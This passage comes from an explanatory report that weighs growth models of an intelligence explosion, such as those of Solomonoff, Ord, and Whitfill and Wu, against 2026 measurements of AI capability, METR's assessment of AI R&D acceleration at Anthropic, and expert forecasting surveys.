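| Computer vision, Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Language models, Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but four of the five ranges include values both above and below 1. The underlying data vary even more than the table shows. Tadepalli pooled four measures of how fast AI is becoming more efficient. Used alone, the measure based on the falling price of running open models would give a ratio of about 1.4, while the one that counts only gains that don't depend on models getting larger would give about 0.1.

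Tadepalli's calculation also measures research effort by the number of staff, but over the same years companies gave their staff far more computers to experiment with. If the computers caused much of the progress, the ratio overstates the researchers' contribution, and adding AI researchers without adding computers would achieve less than the ratio implies.

### Solomonoff's eleven years

The AI researcher Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, had already written down a model that reaches infinity. It concerns hardware. Let c be the size of the computer science community, counting both people and machines, and let x be the computing power that a dollar buys. Both start at 1, at the point when machines can do as much as the human community. Then

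dc/dt = R × x

d(ln x)/dt = a × c

In the first equation, the community grows as people spend money on machines. R is the rate of spending, scaled so that at the starting price R = 1 buys the equivalent of the whole human community each year. According to the second equation, a larger community makes computing cheaper faster. Solomonoff set a at 0.173, so that the price halves every four years if the community stays at its starting size. Combining the equations gives

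dc/dt = a × (c² − 1)/2 + R

The c² term makes the growth hyperbolic for any positive R. Solomonoff calculated that c becomes infinite after 4.6 years if R is 1, after 11.1 years if R is 0.1, and after 21.5 years if R is 0.01. Spending a hundred times less therefore delays that point by only 17 years. He thought an R of 0.1 was realistic, with $10 million a year going into machines that would cost $100 million in total by about 2025.

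Nearly all the growth in this middle case comes at the end. The community reaches ten times its original size about 14 months before the infinite point, and a hundred times about six weeks before. By then the price of computing has to halve every 15 days. Nobody can design a new kind of chip and build a factory for it in 15 days, however many researchers work on it.

Solomonoff knew that the equations would fail, and wrote that infinities in science usually indicate such a breakdown. He still thought hundredfold growth within the 11 years was very likely. His model makes such growth too easy because it assumes that a community of a given size always achieves the same percentage improvement, whereas chipmakers have needed many more researchers for each successive doubling.

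In an afterthought, Solomonoff gave a reason to expect the opposite. Human scientists share ideas through speech, which is slow and leaves out whatever they can't put into words. The parts of one large machine could share everything, so a machine with ten times the capacity might do much more than ten times the science. In Jones's equation, this would mean a λ above 1. No one has evidence on this yet, because the estimates of λ are based on data about human researchers.

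### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

Growth of the form kA^r is either exponential or slower, or else it reaches infinity. Ord shows that this is a peculiarity of the formula. Take

dA/dt = A × log(A)

Starting from 2, A reaches 6.6 after one unit of time, 168 after two and 1.1 million after three. This is double exponential growth, which never reaches infinity.

The reason is how long A takes to grow. When dA/dt is A² and A starts at 1, the time A takes to reach a given value is 1 − 1/A, which is always less than 1, so A passes every finite value before time 1. When dA/dt is A × log(A), the time needed grows like log(log(A)), which increases very slowly but without limit, so A remains finite at every finite time.

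An equation like this could apply if AI researchers help one another, so that each one's contribution is proportional to the logarithm of their number. Ord later found that Kurzweil had proposed the same form in 2003, because Kurzweil could not see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge.

Such cases are rare if feedback is continuous, but AI research goes in cycles. Developers train a model, use it to help design the next one, and train that. Ord calls the length of a cycle the generation time. If that length is fixed, A can't become infinite at any date, because only a finite number of cycles have taken place and each has added a finite amount. Suppose A starts at 1 and each cycle adds A². If every cycle takes one unit of time, A grows to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then about 3.3 million. The continuous version of the same rule becomes infinite at time 1, when the version with cycles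 has only reached 2.

A singularity therefore requires the cycles to get shorter quickly. If they take a year, then six months, then three months, and so on, infinitely many fit into two years, and A becomes infinite even if each cycle adds the same small amount. If they instead take a year, then half a year, then a third of a year, and so on, a million cycles take more than 14 years and the total time has no limit, so there is no singularity however much each cycle adds. Under Ord's theorem, A becomes infinite at a finite date if and only if all the cycles together take a finite time and all the improvements add up to infinity.

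Real improvement cycles seem very unlikely to shrink toward zero. An AI agent can rewrite its own supporting software in seconds, but Ord expects those gains to run out quickly if the underlying model stays the same. Better training methods take months to develop, and a successor to today's chip-printing machines takes decades. AI might shorten all of these delays without eliminating them.

In the path Ord considers most plausible, growth speeds up while AI takes over research from people and the cycles shorten. When the cycles can't get any shorter, growth settles into a much faster exponential, and eventually it levels off. While growth is speeding up, its graph could look exactly like the start of a hyperbola. If some measure of AI grew 10 percent one month, 20 percent the next and 30 percent the month after, many people would announce a singularity, but even if that pattern continued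 forever, the measure would be finite at every date.

Some measures could also become infinite when little has changed in practice. Engineers often measure reliability by the average time between failures. If a system stops failing altogether, this average becomes infinite, even though the system's success rate has risen only from, say, 99.9 percent to 100 percent.

### Do AI researchers need more computers?

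Thorstad takes a general worry about bottlenecks from the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues. A process can go no faster than its slowest part allows, so if nine-tenths of the work becomes instantaneous and the last tenth takes as long as before, the whole process runs only ten times as fast. In AI research, the slow part could be experiments, because researchers often have to train a model to find out whether an idea works.

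In the standard model, labor is the only input to research. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) adds research compute as a second input. The result depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. For example, if the two have equal weight and labor increases a millionfold while compute stays fixed, research effort rises about 250,000-fold when σ is 2 but doesn't quite double when σ is 0.5.

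This changes the condition for an explosion:

| Elasticity σ | What an explosion requires |
|---|---|
| Above 1 | λ greater than β, as in the standard model |
| Exactly 1 | λ × (labor's share of the research input) greater than β |
| Below 1 | β below 0, so that ideas get easier to find |

The last requirement is very demanding. If ideas got easier to find as technology advanced, human researchers could produce an explosion without AI.

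Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from 27 yearly observations of the choices OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek made between 2014 and 2024. During this time computing became much cheaper relative to salaries. A company that can easily replace researchers with computers should respond by buying much more computing per employee. The companies did so, and the resulting estimate was 2.58, which would make an explosion possible.

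However, the models also grew enormously, so a realistic experiment needed far more computing than before. When Whitfill and Wu replaced raw compute with the number of experiments a company could run near the size of its largest models, they estimated σ at −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing unless they can run more experiments.

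The data can't show which of the two estimates is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was one-third of training compute at every company in every year, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. That assumption fixes the number of large experiments in advance, and they acknowledge that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. They also counted all employees, because their source didn't separate researchers from other staff.

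The bottleneck would be less severe if AI researchers could learn more from small experiments. Scaling laws show that this is sometimes possible. But some of the most valuable inventions, including the transformer, help more as models get bigger, so a small test can make a great idea look mediocre. An AI would need very good judgment to recognize such an idea without running a large experiment.

### Ability and efficiency

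Tadepalli questioned a different part of the standard model, the assumption that enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. If that were true, a large enough group of first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

In Tadepalli's model, research consists of many tasks, and AI can do only some of them. Progress can increase the share of tasks that AI is able to do, which Tadepalli calls capability. It can also increase how much work AI does on those tasks with a given amount of compute, which is efficiency. An explosion requires both to improve fast enough:

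λ × η > β (efficiency)

λ × μ > (1 − σ) × β (capability)

For each 1 percent rise in the technology level, efficiency rises by η (eta) percent and the share of tasks that only humans can do falls by μ (mu) percent. The parameter σ (sigma), which is below 1, measures how far extra work on one task can make up for too little on another.

If only efficiency improves, AI needs very little computing power to finish its own tasks, but progress is held up by the tasks people still have to do. If only capability improves, the total amount of AI labor doesn't grow, because the same computers are spread across more tasks.

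Tadepalli estimated capability by the length of tasks that AI systems complete in half of their attempts, measured by how long the tasks take skilled humans. This length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. By combining the trend with data on how long different tasks take, Tadepalli calculated that each doubling lets AI take over about 60 percent of the remaining human work. The model holds compute fixed, so only the part of the trend that came from better software counts.

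Expressed as ratios that have to exceed 1, the estimates are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency. Capability seems to have plenty of room to spare, while a reduction of about 6 percent in the efficiency ratio would be enough to prevent an explosion. Tadepalli then drew 200,000 combinations of inputs from the ranges in the published evidence:

| Outcome | Share of combinations |
|---|---|
| Both fast enough, so an explosion occurs | 49% |
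| Only capability fast enough | 37% |
| Only efficiency fast enough | 7% |
| Neither fast enough | 7% |

Tadepalli warns against reading the 49 percent as the probability of an explosion. The figure is based on old, noisy data, and the model leaves out experimental compute, which could prevent an explosion in many of the combinations that produce one here. The model also leaves out AI that is better than any human at choosing what to investigate, which could have the opposite effect.

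In the model, whether an explosion occurs depends mostly on how fast AI is becoming cheaper to run at a fixed level of performance. None of the combinations in the fifth with the slowest efficiency gains produced an explosion, while 85 percent of those in the fastest fifth did. AI companies could measure the rate of these gains much better than outsiders can.

### A large but finite acceleration

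Human-level machine intelligence alone doesn't produce an explosion in any of these models. The most important assumption is whether AI labor can replace experiments. If it can't, a shortage of computers ends the acceleration early, unless ideas get easier to find. If it can, the outcome depends on whether λ exceeds β, and estimates of their ratio are too close to 1 to settle that. A literal singularity would also need the length of research cycles to shrink toward zero, which we have little reason to expect.

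But progress could speed up greatly even if r is below 1. Suppose a company with 1,000 researchers has enough computers to run AI systems that do the work of a million. If λ is 0.5, progress immediately becomes about 32 times as fast under Jones's equation, because research labor has grown 1,000-fold and the square root of 1,000 is about 32. If r is 0.7, the growth rate then falls, but it has only halved by the time A has grown tenfold.

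The shortage of experiments also limits progress here. If σ is 0.5 and compute and labor have equal weight, as in the illustration above, those million AI researchers would speed up progress by at most 41 percent, which would benefit shareholders but would not transform human life.

Between these cases, change could still become very hard for people to follow. Ord points out that a constant tenfold speed-up, with no change in the shape of the curve, would bring a decade of progress every year. Tenfold is also the largest speed-up possible in Thorstad's example of a bottleneck. Solomonoff imagined a hundredfold speed-up and asked his readers to picture relativity, cars, quantum mechanics, space travel, nuclear bombs, lasers and computers all arriving in a single year.

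## What current AI systems can do

Models of runaway progress assume machines that can replace human researchers. Nobody had built such a machine by early December 2026, but AI systems were already doing a good deal of difficult intellectual work. Several groups have tried to measure how much, and a few have also tried to find out whether AI is speeding up its own development.

### How long a task can AI finish?

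METR rates AI models by their time horizons, the kind of measure Tadepalli used for capability. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50 percent horizon as the length of task, measured by how long human experts take, at which the model should succeed half the time. A model with a ten-hour horizon may need only minutes to finish a task that takes experts ten hours.

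Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes how METR calculates a model's time horizon. METR has skilled people do the tasks and records their times. It runs each model about eight times on each task, then fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of the human time. The horizon is the human time at which the predicted chance of success is 50 percent. For example, a model that completed 90 percent of ten-minute tasks and 10 percent of 96-hour tasks would have a horizon of about four hours.

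When METR introduced the measure in March 2025, the best model had a horizon of about an hour. METR (2026) estimated that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In METR's update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that horizons now double about every 3.6 months. Public models reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. At the earlier pace, a one-hour horizon in March 2025 would have grown to only about seven hours by November 2026.

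The growth rate is more certain than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) redid the analysis allowing for errors in the human times, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10 percent. But if the people METR timed were unusually fast or slow, by as much as one person typically differs from another, every horizon would be wrong by a factor of 2.3. The horizons are also uncertain because long tasks are scarce. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in METR's January 2026 set took people eight hours or more, and *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives a range of 5 to 66 hours for a single model's horizon.

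AI companies have begun to publish similar figures for their own work, and these are much lower. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often coding agents, AI systems that write and run programs, completed research tasks at the company without help.

| Time a person would need | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

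A curve like METR's, fitted to these figures, reaches a 50 percent success rate at a task length of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. These estimates are rough because there are only two points for each month, but they imply that the task length doubled about every five months.

Ramez Naam, the novelist who doubted that machines could keep designing better machines, thinks a 50 percent success rate is too low a standard. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* estimates that agents succeed 80 percent of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Naam calculates that the horizons inferred from benchmarks are 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google. The rough curve for OpenAI also gives about 16 minutes at 80 percent in October, up from about 13 in March. If that is right, agents got much better in those seven months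 at long tasks they had usually failed, but hardly more reliable on short ones.

Some of the gap comes from whose time is measured. METR times skilled people who are new to the code, and Naam notes that a specialist might be up to ten times faster. A 27-hour task on METR's scale could therefore take a specialist less than three hours, close to the 2.2 hours from OpenAI's figures. The two sources roughly agree at a 50 percent success rate. They disagree about reliability, probably because benchmark tasks have clear instructions and a definite right answer, while much real work has neither.

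### Freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tests AI agents on paid projects that freelancers had already completed in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Half of the projects had taken the freelancer more than about 11 hours. An agent gets the client's original instructions and files, and human judges decide whether a reasonable client would find its result at least as good as the freelancer's.

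In October 2025 the best agent successfully completed 2.5 percent of projects. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, and about 21 percent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

The 41 percent figure is probably the best single measure of how well AI does ordinary computer work, because the projects were not written to suit a machine and the judges look at the whole product. It doesn't mean that AI can do 41 percent of jobs, since the index leaves out projects that involve talking with the client or working in a team. Freelancers also have to find customers, work out what they really want and fix whatever they complain about. And an agent that fails on 59 percent of projects, without identifying which ones, still needs a person to check everything it delivers.

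### Research mathematics

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's mathematics test for AI models. Mathematicians wrote the problems in its hardest level, Tier 4, to resemble short research projects, but each has a definite answer that a computer can check. When Epoch AI launched Tier 4 in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 percent of the problems. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on a revised version in September 2026 and solved the last problem that no AI had solved before. Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, meaning that its scores no longer distinguish the best models from one another.

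Those problems all had known answers. Open problems are a harder test, and AI has now solved some famous ones, with varying amounts of human help.

The most famous is the Riemann hypothesis of 1859, which concerns the points where a certain function equals zero. Those points determine how regularly the prime numbers are spread among the whole numbers. Anthropic's model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved it in November 2026, and thezvi's *AI #196* credits them jointly. Their proof ran to 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and Anthropic then used Claude to cut it to 76,000 lines.

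A month earlier, AI had refuted the exponential time hypothesis. The hypothesis concerned 3-SAT, the problem of setting n switches on or off to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving up to three switches. Trying every setting takes 2^n steps, and the hypothesis held that the number of steps must grow exponentially with n for any method. OpenAI released a refutation on 26 October. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives another and reports that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm with no human input. Human researchers posted simpler proofs within days, according to the computer scientist Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026).

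People played a larger part in Google DeepMind's proof of one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture in number theory, posted on 2 December. Radar Digital's *DeepMind says it has proven a case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026) describes a team of AI agents guided by the mathematician Carlo Pagano.

These results show that a machine can have an original idea that experts missed, at least in mathematics. They are weaker evidence about other work, because a proof is unusually easy to check. An AI system can make thousands of bad attempts at a theorem and keep the one that passes, but a hospital can't do the same with treatments. People also chose which problems were worth solving. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), Terence Tao and 24 other Fields Medal winners accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but said this is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding.

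### Judgment and physical work

AI is weaker at tasks that are hard to score. In one task in METR's November update, models had to design new tests of AI systems for METR's researchers. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the researchers found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But METR found that models were improving at hard-to-score tasks, so these gaps may close.

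*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can recognize a good research idea. Experienced AI safety researchers compared pairs of research proposals, and the test uses 92 pairs on which they felt confident. Claude Fable 5 agreed with them on 60 percent of the pairs, while another human researcher would agree on an estimated 77 percent. Guessing would give 50 percent, and with only 92 pairs, 60 percent is barely distinguishable from that. The test also has no firm right answers, since experts would disagree with each other on about a quarter of the pairs.

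This pattern fits the way companies train reasoning models, using problems whose answers a program can check. The speed-up that Epoch AI found was mainly in programming and mathematics. A choice of research direction may take months to show results, and no program can mark it right or wrong.

Performance also varies widely within a single job. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 35 percent of those that involved launching one and 25 percent of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models. People remain central to the company's research, partly because they have to handle what the agents can't.

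AI is further behind at physical work. In January 2026 a researcher at METR (2026) estimated that Claude 4.5 Sonnet had a time horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in a real kitchen. The researcher also noted that horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software tasks, because models often misread what they see. Newer models may well do better than Claude 4.5 Sonnet, which dates from 2025, but they would have to improve enormously to match AI's performance on software tasks.

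### Has AI reached human level?

The answer depends on what "human level" means.

| What the machine must do | Evidence from 2026 | Reached by December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Solve very hard problems with checkable answers | FrontierMath Tier 4 and several famous open problems | Yes |
| Complete freelance projects as well as a professional | 41.3% of projects on the Remote Labor Index | Less than half of the time |
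| Do AI research without people | Agents at OpenAI complete 35% of 4–8-hour tasks | No |
| Do the full range of intellectual work | Poor results in designing tests and judging proposals | No |
| Do physical work too | A two-minute horizon for making coffee, for a 2025 model | No |

No machine has reached human level across the full range of intellectual work, which is the standard that matters for the machine-intelligence claim. It is a demanding standard because one persistent weakness is enough to fail it. For example, a machine that could discover new medicines and run a company would not qualify if it wrote bad novels.

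How close current systems seem to human level also depends on which humans they are compared with. Baig and colleagues compared Claude with experienced researchers, but most people could only guess which of two AI safety proposals is better. Current systems look much closer to human level by Chalmers's standard, which is the intelligence of an average person, although the average person can learn a new job over several months and makes fewer baffling mistakes.

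*Quickly, There's No Time*, by thezvi, distinguishes AI that can fully automate AI research from AI that can do every task people do on a computer. The argument for runaway progress requires only the first, because an AI that could only do AI research might still start an intelligence explosion, then use the resulting progress to learn everything else. The most important evidence for assessing that argument is how much AI already contributes to AI research.

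### Programmers with and without AI

In 2025, METR ran the most rigorous early test of whether AI speeds up programmers, a randomized trial in which 16 experienced programmers worked on open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. They took 19 percent longer when they could, but afterwards believed that AI had made them about 20 percent faster. METR called the slowdown surprising in a summary quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog.

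In the talk *Why Agent Hype can fall short of reality*, METR researcher Becker (2025) attributes the conflict with rising benchmark scores to different standards for success. On a benchmark, any code that passes the tests counts. The owner of a mature project also wants code that other people can read and maintain, and may spend longer repairing an AI's work than writing the code from scratch.

The trial is now out of date, because it tested the tools of early 2025, and it covered only a few experts working in familiar code. METR (2026) tried to repeat it, but some programmers no longer wanted to take part if they might have to work without AI, and others held back the tasks on which they expected AI to help most. METR also paid them $50 an hour instead of $150, which gave them less reason to accept working without AI. It concluded that its new estimate of AI's benefit was probably too low,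 and that the problem would grow as the tools improved.

Surveys avoid this problem but rely on people's impressions, which were wrong in 2025. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, people who work with AI tools typically said the tools made them about three times as fast but raised the value of their work by a factor of only 1.4 to 2. One reason for the difference is that people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have considered not worth doing.

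OpenAI asked its researchers how much of their team's computing power they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months and, separately, how much of its staff. The median answers were 30 percent of the computing power and 40 percent of the staff. If a team's output is proportional to its size, giving up 40 percent of the staff makes sense only if agents make the remaining staff at least 1.67 times as productive. Asking about trade-offs is more careful than asking researchers how much faster they work, but these trade-offs were hypothetical.

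Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, argues that Anthropic could be producing much more code while its research speeds up far less. If coding takes half of a researcher's time and AI makes it instantaneous, research becomes at most twice as fast. Beyond that, extra code mostly lets people test additional, less valuable ideas. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions, but his argument fits the finding that AI has increased coding activity far more than software releases.

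### Choosing which experiments to run

Researchers also have to decide which experiments are worth running. If experiments are the bottleneck in AI research, better choices could relieve it, because learning the same amount from half as many experiments in effect doubles the available computing power.

*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measured this skill with eight open-ended problems typical of work at AI companies. The tested model designs experiments and interprets the results, while a separate coding agent carries them out. Every model uses the same coding agent, so none can score higher just by writing better code. Each attempt ends after 40 hours of H100 chip use or 120 hours of elapsed time. Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two for each problem, and used the best human attempt as the standard.

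Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best experts, matching their scores with less than half as much. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so the true advantage may be small. The model's attempts cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts'. The best models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with about every 14 months before that.

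The models' final scores double every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. Efficiency can still double every three months if extra experiments raise scores slowly. For example, if a researcher needs ten times as many experiments to raise a score by a tenth, a model that scores a tenth higher counts as ten times as efficient. The three-month doubling is therefore relevant to how much research a fixed supply of chips can support, but it doesn't mean that models make discoveries twice as good every three months.

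Sherburn's test also gives the model a problem to work on, but research taste includes choosing the problem. Comparing research proposals, which Claude did badly, is closer to that choice than Sherburn's test is.

AI did less well in an earlier test that included the whole job. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes how METR used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Since May 2024, contestants had cut the time from about 45 minutes to less than two. METR estimated that people needed about 16 hours of work, or $2,500, for each further 1 percent improvement. It then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on the record from March 2026, and the best two achieved gains of about 1 and 1.5 percent. METR calculated that people and AI would achieve equal gains at a budget of between zero and $3,300, depending on the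 model, and that people would achieve more than AI with a larger budget.

The contest's maintainer thought about 70 percent of the AI's ideas were usable, though many weren't very original. METR published this test in July, and none of the six models was as recent as Opus 5.5. The test also started from a program that people had already improved about 80 times, which left few easy gains.

### Inside Anthropic

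None of these tests measures the progress of a whole company. METR tried to measure that in a study of Anthropic that ended in late October 2026. Its researchers saw internal surveys, records of computing power and test results for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The public evidence relies on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. According to a result thezvi quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval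 1.5 to 2.8). An earlier estimate of about 1.7 left out the newest unreleased models.

METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's rough estimate as 80 percent. If the causes simply add up, Anthropic would have been progressing about twice as fast as before with AI's help, and about 1.2 times as fast without it. The staff mostly used AI as an assistant, though METR saw signs that AI would soon make larger contributions on its own.

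The evidence that AI caused the speed-up is weaker than the evidence that the speed-up happened. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but that doesn't establish AI as the cause. It had no comparison group, such as a similar company doing the same research without AI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that employees who used the best internal model considered themselves about 12 times as productive. METR gave these answers very little weight, because they came from informal polls and because speeding up individual employees doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

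The doubling may also be an overestimate. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, where AI has been improving fastest, and METR acknowledged that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, in which case a return to normal would look like an acceleration. Naam adds that part of Anthropic's rise came from catching up with its competitors. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of it.

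Outsiders can't settle these disagreements, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement by Anthropic's Sam McCandlish, who accepted that the deletions make METR's work harder to check but argued that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would give competitors a "roadmap" for going faster too. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and said it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up the research.

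McCandlish's reason is plausible, but also convenient for a company that was about to sell shares. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that some critics doubt METR can hold Anthropic to account while it depends on the company for access. METR takes no payment for such work, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, but AI companies give it free use of their models. Despite this dependence, METR publicly reported that Anthropic had deleted important evidence and criticized the company's August risk report for understating the acceleration.

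Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration of AI progress, which the company meets if it either observes such a speed-up or expects one. Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom thezvi quotes, thought after reading the assessment that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its share sale that it had met the threshold, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress rather than on observations of current models. This statement is therefore partly a forecast and doesn't independently confirm METR's measurement.

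### Faster progress and the chance of an explosion

We would expect the pace to double early in an intelligence explosion, but a doubling would also appear without one. In the standard growth model, an explosion requires r = 1 + λ − β to exceed 1, which means the benefit of extra researchers (λ) must outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas (β).

Suppose λ is 0.5. Progress then doubles when AI makes the research workforce effectively four times as large, whatever β is. If β is 0.3, r is 1.2 and growth will eventually explode. If β is 0.8, r is 0.7 and growth will slow unless the company adds more computers or people. METR's measurement fits both cases equally well.

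To tell whether r is above or below 1, researchers would have to track the growth rate as AI improves while computing power stays the same. The growth rate would double after AI became about 32 times as efficient at research if r is 1.2, and halve after a tenfold gain if r is 0.7. Either change would take a while to show up in noisy test scores. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress at Anthropic in the next 12 months, but it was not confident about this, and Anthropic deleted the analysis from the public report. Anthropic also keeps adding computers, which can keep progress accelerating for years even if r is below 1.

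## Expert surveys and the record of past predictions

Since 2016, the research project AI Impacts has asked AI researchers when AI will reach human level and how fast progress would be afterwards, two things that tests of today's systems don't show. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the newest survey, from December 2024.

### When researchers expect machines to outdo people

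AI Impacts asks when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents must consider whether this is feasible, not whether companies would adopt it, and assume that science continues without major disruption. This standard is stricter than human-level machine intelligence because it includes physical work and cost. The table gives the years by which respondents saw a 50 percent chance of machines meeting it.

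| Survey | Respondents | Machines better at every task | Every occupation automatable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

Over eight years, the time experts expected it to take for machines to become better than people at every task fell from 45 years to 18. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2025) reports an earlier survey, from 2012 and 2013, that used an easier standard. Experts in that survey gave an even chance that by 2040 to 2050 a machine could do most professions as well as a typical person.

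Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses for the 2024 round and that about 10 percent replied. The sample probably has too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less in the journals and conferences AI Impacts drew on. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns of a bias in the other direction, since people optimistic about AI may be more likely to work in the field. The answers were also 21 months old when AI Impacts published them in September 2026, and a lot had happened in the meantime.

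The gap between the last two columns is a more serious problem. A job consists of tasks, so machines that did every task better and more cheaply could do every job. Yet in 2023 the same survey put the two dates 69 years apart. The blogger thezvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, wrote that the contrast "makes no sense". Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the report on the 2023 round, admit that they don't know the cause. People asked about jobs may have had the hardest cases in mind, because they first had to consider surgeons, truck drivers and others, and then name a job that would be among the last to be automated.

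In the 2023 survey, even the question about tasks produced different answers depending on its form. Respondents given probabilities and asked for years expected a 50 percent chance within 17 years, while the answers of those given years and asked for probabilities implied 34 years. The question about jobs produced an estimate of 93 years, so someone could quote the same survey in support of a wait of either 17 or 93 years.

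The Forecasting Research Institute runs a separate panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting world events. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercial system that outperforms nine out of ten professionals on nearly all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost. According to its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert in April and May 2026 saw an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median forecast for the date is 2050.

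The panel's 50 percent chance of 2050 or earlier assumes that it happens at all, which the panel considers 80 percent likely. The overall chance by 2050 is therefore 40 percent. Going by the panel's other answers, it reaches 50 percent in the late 2050s. That is later than the date from AI Impacts, even though the panel's definition leaves out physical work.

### Views on an intelligence explosion

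In 2023 AI Impacts asked about an argument, much like Good's, that if AI does nearly all research and development, the feedback could make technological progress more than ten times as fast within five years. The median respondent gave the argument an "even chance (41-60%)" of being broadly correct, the same as in 2016 and 2022.

Respondents were more cautious about the short run when answering related questions. The median respondent saw a 20 percent chance that technological progress would be dramatically faster two years after machines became better than people at every task, and an 80 percent chance after thirty years. The median chance that machines would be vastly better than people at every profession was 10 percent after two years and 60 percent after thirty. Grace and colleagues conclude that the typical respondent did not expect an intelligence explosion but took the possibility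 seriously.

In a smaller study of a more measurable speed-up, METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 8 specialists in AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters how likely AI was to soon progress as much in two years as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the medians as 20 percent for the specialists and 8 percent for the superforecasters. The superforecasters' median rose to 18 percent when they assumed that AI would outperform human researchers on month-long projects. A year later, METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before, which approaches the threefold speed-up in the study, though from a different baseline.

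Interviews help explain why people disagree. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) is based on interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. The researchers agreed that AI could come to improve itself, but those at universities were more skeptical of explosive growth than those at the leading companies. Company researchers may be better informed because they see unreleased systems, but they also have careers, and often shares, that depend on rapid progress. The sample was small because only 25 of the 182 people invited agreed to take part.

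### Do researchers think a breakthrough is needed?

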